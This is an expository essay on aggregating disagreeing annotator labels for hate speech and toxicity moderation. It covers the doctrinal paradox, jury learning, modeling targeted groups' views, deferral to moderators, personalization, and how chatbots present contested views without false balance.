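A forum that splits a broad question into narrower ones also has to decide when to combine the answers. Suppose it defines a comment as hateful if it both targets a group and demeans that group, and three raters answer as follows:

| | Targets a group? | Demeans? | Hateful, by the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grace** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
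| **Hugo** | Yes | No | No |
| **Iris** | No | Yes | No |

If the forum takes a majority vote on each question, both get two "yes" votes, so the comment is hateful. If it takes a majority vote on the raters' overall verdicts, the comment is not hateful, because only Grace answers "yes" to both questions. The raters and the definition are the same in both cases, and nobody has reasoned badly. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

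The opposite can happen when a rule bans anything with at least one of several features. Suppose a building bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. One rater thinks a dog is only large, another thinks it is only badly groomed, and a third thinks it only looks aggressive. Two of the three raters reject each feature, so a vote on the features allows the dog, even though all three think it breaks the rule.

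*Dealing with Disagreements* warned that majority labels may not be internally consistent. The paradox shows that this can happen within a single item, even when the same raters answer every question. Users of a dataset that stores only the majority answer to each narrow question can't see the inconsistency.

If the questions have right answers, the forum can compare how often each method is wrong. Suppose each of the three raters is right 80% of the time on each question, and their errors are independent. When a comment both targets and demeans a group, voting on the questions identifies it as hateful about 80% of the time, while voting on the verdicts does so about 70% of the time. But when a comment meets only one of the two conditions, voting on the questions wrongly calls it hateful about 9% of the time, compared with about 7% for voting on the verdicts. A forum that worries more about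 missed hate speech than about false alarms may therefore prefer to vote on the questions.

Accuracy can't settle the matter if the raters are deciding what the forum should tolerate. Voting on the questions would then impose a result that two of the three oppose. But it would give the writer reasons she can dispute, such as the finding that her comment demeans someone. Under a vote on verdicts, the two raters who would let the comment stay have no reason in common.

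### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets a developer decide whose predicted judgments settle a case. It requires a dataset with separate labels and some information about each rater. Gordon and colleagues designed it to work like this:

1. The developer allots twelve seats, for instance three each to Black, White, Hispanic and Asian raters. She can also specify gender, politics or any other trait that the dataset records.
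2. A model predicts how every rater in the dataset would label the new comment. It combines a numerical representation of the text with representations of the rater and of the groups she belongs to, much as a film site predicts what a particular subscriber will enjoy.
3. The system fills the seats at random with suitable raters, and averages their predicted scores or takes a majority vote.
4. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the experiments, and returns the result of the median jury. It also shows how the other juries came out.

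The jurors never see the comment or talk to one another, so they are a jury only in a loose sense. But the developer has to state whose judgments she is using and can see how much the result depends on that choice.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments that raters had scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. An ordinary classifier missed individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average, and the jury model missed them by 0.61. With information only about the raters' groups, the jury model's error was 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from information about individual raters. Among the racial groups reported, the ordinary classifier's error was largest for Black raters, at 1.12, and the jury model cut it to 0.65. For 550 comments with ten raters each, the jury model predicted the raters' average score with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for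 the ordinary classifier.

The researchers also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset. On average, these juries reversed the ordinary classifier's decision on about 14% of comments, and raters had disagreed more about those comments than about the others.

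The study had no independent standard for the right decision, so a reversal isn't necessarily an improvement. Some reversals may have come from the new model rather than from the moderators' choice of jurors. Separating the two would require running the jury model with the dataset's original mix of raters and counting how many decisions changed.

The jury also needs a voting rule. In this experiment, a comment counted as toxic if the jury's average score was at least 1, which meant "slightly toxic". If three of twelve jurors give a comment the maximum score of 4 and the other nine give it 0, the average is exactly 1 and the comment counts as toxic. A majority vote would have found it not toxic, by nine to three. A platform that publishes the makeup of its jury but not its voting rule has not fully explained how it decides.

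Jury learning includes two extensions that make its decisions easier to examine. Conditional juries change with the subject, so a platform could reserve six seats for women when a comment concerns sexual harassment. Counterfactual juries show the smallest change in membership that would reverse a decision. Suppose a jury has four women and eight men, and the model predicts that the women would give a comment an average score of 1.6 and the men 0.6. The jury's average is 0.93, so the comment is labeled not toxic. With five women and seven men, the average would be 1.02 and the label would be toxic. Someone who appeals the decision can point out that it depended on a single seat.

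Gordon and colleagues want platforms to publish their juries and let outsiders try different ones. They compare this to a *Batson* challenge, in which a party to an American court case objects that the other side has removed a juror on forbidden grounds. They admit that a developer who chooses racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a company could use the jury to avoid blame for its decisions. The jury's fairness therefore depends on how its members are chosen, and someone still has to decide which comments it judges.

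Later results for jury learning are mixed. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the paper's own model and several others on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the toxicity dataset, where Gordon and colleagues had first shown its success. The new test used a different language model, and only 40% of the raters overlapped between the training and test data. The limited overlap may have hurt a method whose advantage came largely from modeling individual raters.

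### Asking the people a comment targets

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that a person who chooses a jury by hand may not recognize whom a comment insults, or may pick jurors who share her opinions. Their system instead tries to identify the group the comment targets, then predicts what members of that group would say.

If a comment insults Black women, one model lists the groups the text may harm, and the system matches that list against descriptions of the raters. A second model predicts each matching rater's score from 0 to 4, using the text, her demographic details and her answers to a short survey about life online. The survey covers, for example, whether she has been a target of toxic comments and whether she thinks they are a problem. The system can then compare the targeted group's predicted scores with the majority's view.

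Across all raters, the demographic details and survey answers together reduced the average error in predicting individual scores from 0.88 to 0.69. The error in predicting the targeted group's average score fell from 0.76 to 0.59. This is a real gain, but an error of 0.59 is still large when a decision depends on a cutoff. If the group's true average is 1.3 and the prediction is 0.7, a system with a cutoff of 1 will leave up a comment that the group finds offensive.

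Identifying the target was harder. In a check of 100 comments, the model named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of the right ones 81% of the time. The groups it missed were most often attacked for their race or religion. The data on raters appears to include how important religion is to them but not which religion they follow, so the system may find nobody to match with a comment about Muslims. The system also has no rule for deciding which group's view should prevail when a comment sets one group against another.

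Listening to the targeted group doesn't always mean removing more content. *ModelCitizens* suggests that outsiders may overestimate the harm to some groups because Americans have become more sensitive about them. Members of a group don't all agree, either. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein also predict how much a group's members will disagree, but say such models can't replace recruiting more of those people.

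### Do these models learn about groups or individuals?

Both methods depend on whether a model can learn how groups of people judge. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on five datasets covering tasks such as rating offensiveness and politeness. Along with each text, they gave the model either the rater's age, gender, race and education or a number identifying the rater. The demographic details improved predictions of how known raters would judge new texts, but the identifying number improved them much more. For raters who were not in the training data, neither improved predictions much over the text alone.

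The model had apparently used the details to identify individual raters. It improved most for raters whose combination of traits was unique, and little for those with common combinations. If the only 70-year-old Asian woman with a doctorate in a dataset is unusually strict, a model can learn how she rates without learning anything about older Asian women in general.

This could also explain some of the success of Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's system, because fewer than 9% of the combinations of survey and demographic answers in their data belonged to more than one rater. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because a version whose only information about raters was their race, social media use and opinion of toxic posts had an error of 0.79, against 0.88 for the text alone. An average of about 31 raters shared each combination of those answers, so the model usually couldn't have used them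 to identify one person. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) also reports that rich combinations of traits contribute substantially to predictions, unlike single traits.

This problem affects jury learning less than it affects a system that predicts the views of people who gave it no labels, because the jurors are real raters whose past labels are available. But if a forum wants the judgment of teenage refugees and none of them labeled anything, it has little reason, on this evidence, to trust a prediction based on their age and background. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that three attempts to repair hate speech classifiers after labeling did not restore their accuracy on contested comments. It argues that the affected communities have to take part in the labeling.

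Asking a model how a group would react also risks eliciting stereotypes. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) tries to limit this with a prompt that asks whether, compared with a broad pool of people, the rater's group would find a post more offensive, less offensive or about the same. The prompt describes "about the same" as the expected answer whenever the group reads the post much as everyone else does.

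### Leaving hard cases to people

A system can also send the comment to a human moderator. Suppose a review has a loss of 0.3, on the scale where a wrongful removal has a loss of 1 and a missed hateful comment has a loss of 3, and the moderator is always right. Leaving the comment up has a lower expected loss than a review if the probability that it is hateful is below 0.1, and removing it does if the probability is above 0.7. The forum should send everything in between to the moderator, including a comment with a probability of 0.4. If a review has a loss above 0.75, the forum should never use one.

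Separate labels can help to select these cases, because a model of individual raters can distinguish two situations that produce the same soft label. It may predict that four particular raters will almost certainly call a comment hateful and the other six almost certainly won't, or that each of the ten has a 40% chance of doing so. In the first case the raters have a stable disagreement. In the second the model can't confidently predict any rater's label, and more context may help.

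A moderator can discover that an apparent threat is a line from a song, which may settle the case. But if the raters understood the comment and disagreed about what the forum should tolerate, the moderator is only adding an eleventh opinion, which overrides the other ten. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein suggest giving some of these decisions to people from the affected community. This may be fairer, but it still requires choosing who should have authority.

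Even when the system abstains, the forum has to show or hide the comment until a moderator reviews it. If reviews take two days and most people read a comment within an hour of its posting, this temporary choice matters more than the moderator's decision.

### Giving each user a different answer

Sometimes a system doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If raters disagree about swearing, for example, a forum can let each member choose how much of it to see, so that readers who dislike it can hide it without stopping anyone else from reading it.

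This works much less well when a comment affects people besides its reader. An immigrant can hide posts that urge her neighbors to drive her out of town, but her neighbors will still see them. A person who believes a false rumor about a vaccine may choose a feed that repeats it, and his children may miss their vaccinations. Some decisions can't vary by user, such as whether to ban an account or operate on a patient.

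Fleisig and colleagues say that personalization changes the problem but doesn't necessarily solve it, because someone has to decide when it is appropriate. It also requires data about the user. If Orlikowski and colleagues are right, a forum can't learn much from a new member's age, gender, race and education about what she finds offensive. The forum would have to ask her to label some posts or let her adjust the settings. Choosing posts for her according to what other women her age tolerate would be a guess based on a stereotype.

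### Presenting several views

A chatbot has more options than a classifier because one reply can describe several positions. If someone asks whether forums should ban insults to religion, the chatbot can explain why some people want to protect believers from abuse and why others fear for free speech. People who disagree about the policy might all accept this answer as fair.

Raters' preferences also conflict less often than they appear to when raters choose between two replies. In an example from Fleisig and colleagues, one rater prefers a reply because it is not discriminatory, and another prefers a different reply because it is concise. A third reply that is both could satisfy them, but a system given only the number of people who chose each original reply would have no information pointing to it.

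Describing several views can mislead people when one of them is clearly right. Suppose a parent asks whether a vaccine causes infertility, and careful studies have found that it doesn't. A reply with one paragraph for each side would suggest that the question is open. This is false balance, and it can occur even if every sentence in the reply is true.

Dividing the space according to raters' votes wouldn't fix this. If four of ten laypeople believe the rumor, giving it 40% of the reply makes it look far better supported than it is. On factual questions, a reply should give each view space in proportion to the evidence for it. The chatbot can still mention that many people believe the rumor, since the parent may have heard it from them, as long as it says the rumor is false.

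Even a consensus among experts should count only as much as the evidence behind it. Ten specialists who all rely on one flawed study add little to what that study shows, and a dissenter who found the flaw should get more space than one expert among many normally would. On questions of value, the chatbot can describe the main positions and the reasons for them, but someone has to choose which positions are worth describing. In a reply about immigration policy, giving equal respect to the view that immigrants are subhuman is a moral choice, and so is leaving that view out.

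Developers have written rules for such cases. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly and give them attention in proportion to the evidence. On moral questions, it should generally give context without taking a side, but it should call violations of fundamental human rights wrong. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should be balanced and reticent where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should answer plainly and not present a false balance for the sake of even-handedness.

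Both companies separate settled facts from contested values, roughly as perspectivists' critics would want, and both treat some moral questions as closed. These rules are also a form of aggregation, since the company decides which disputes its model will present as disputes. But people can read the rules and argue with them, unlike a majority vote hidden in a dataset.

### Fair terms without agreement

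If perspectivism only postpones aggregation, as the objection goes, then a forum that decides while people still disagree seems simply to overrule some of them. Edenberg and Wood answer this in a passage that Fleisig and colleagues quote, where they write that people in a free society can "find fair terms of social cooperation without requiring everyone to agree".

For a forum, fair terms might include a public rule that treats comments about Christians and Muslims alike, reasons for each removal, and an appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. A member whose comment is removed could then accept that the forum treated her fairly while still thinking the comment was harmless, and the forum wouldn't have to record her opinion as an error. Keeping each rater's label helps because the forum can tell her how the raters split and whether a different rule would have changed the result.

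The argument applies to disagreements about how to live together, so it doesn't help much with questions of fact. If a fair panel of doctors misses a tumor, the patient has no reason to accept the diagnosis once a biopsy proves it wrong.

People also disagree about which terms are fair. A member who cares most about free speech may object to letting three of ten raters remove a comment, while a member who often receives abuse may object to requiring a majority. A forum can let its members vote on the threshold, but it then needs a rule for counting those votes. A small group that suffers most of the abuse could lose that vote as well. The forum might protect such a group by guaranteeing it a right of appeal or some seats on every jury. Some members will think that unfair too, and the forum will have to give them its reasons and go ahead without their agreement.
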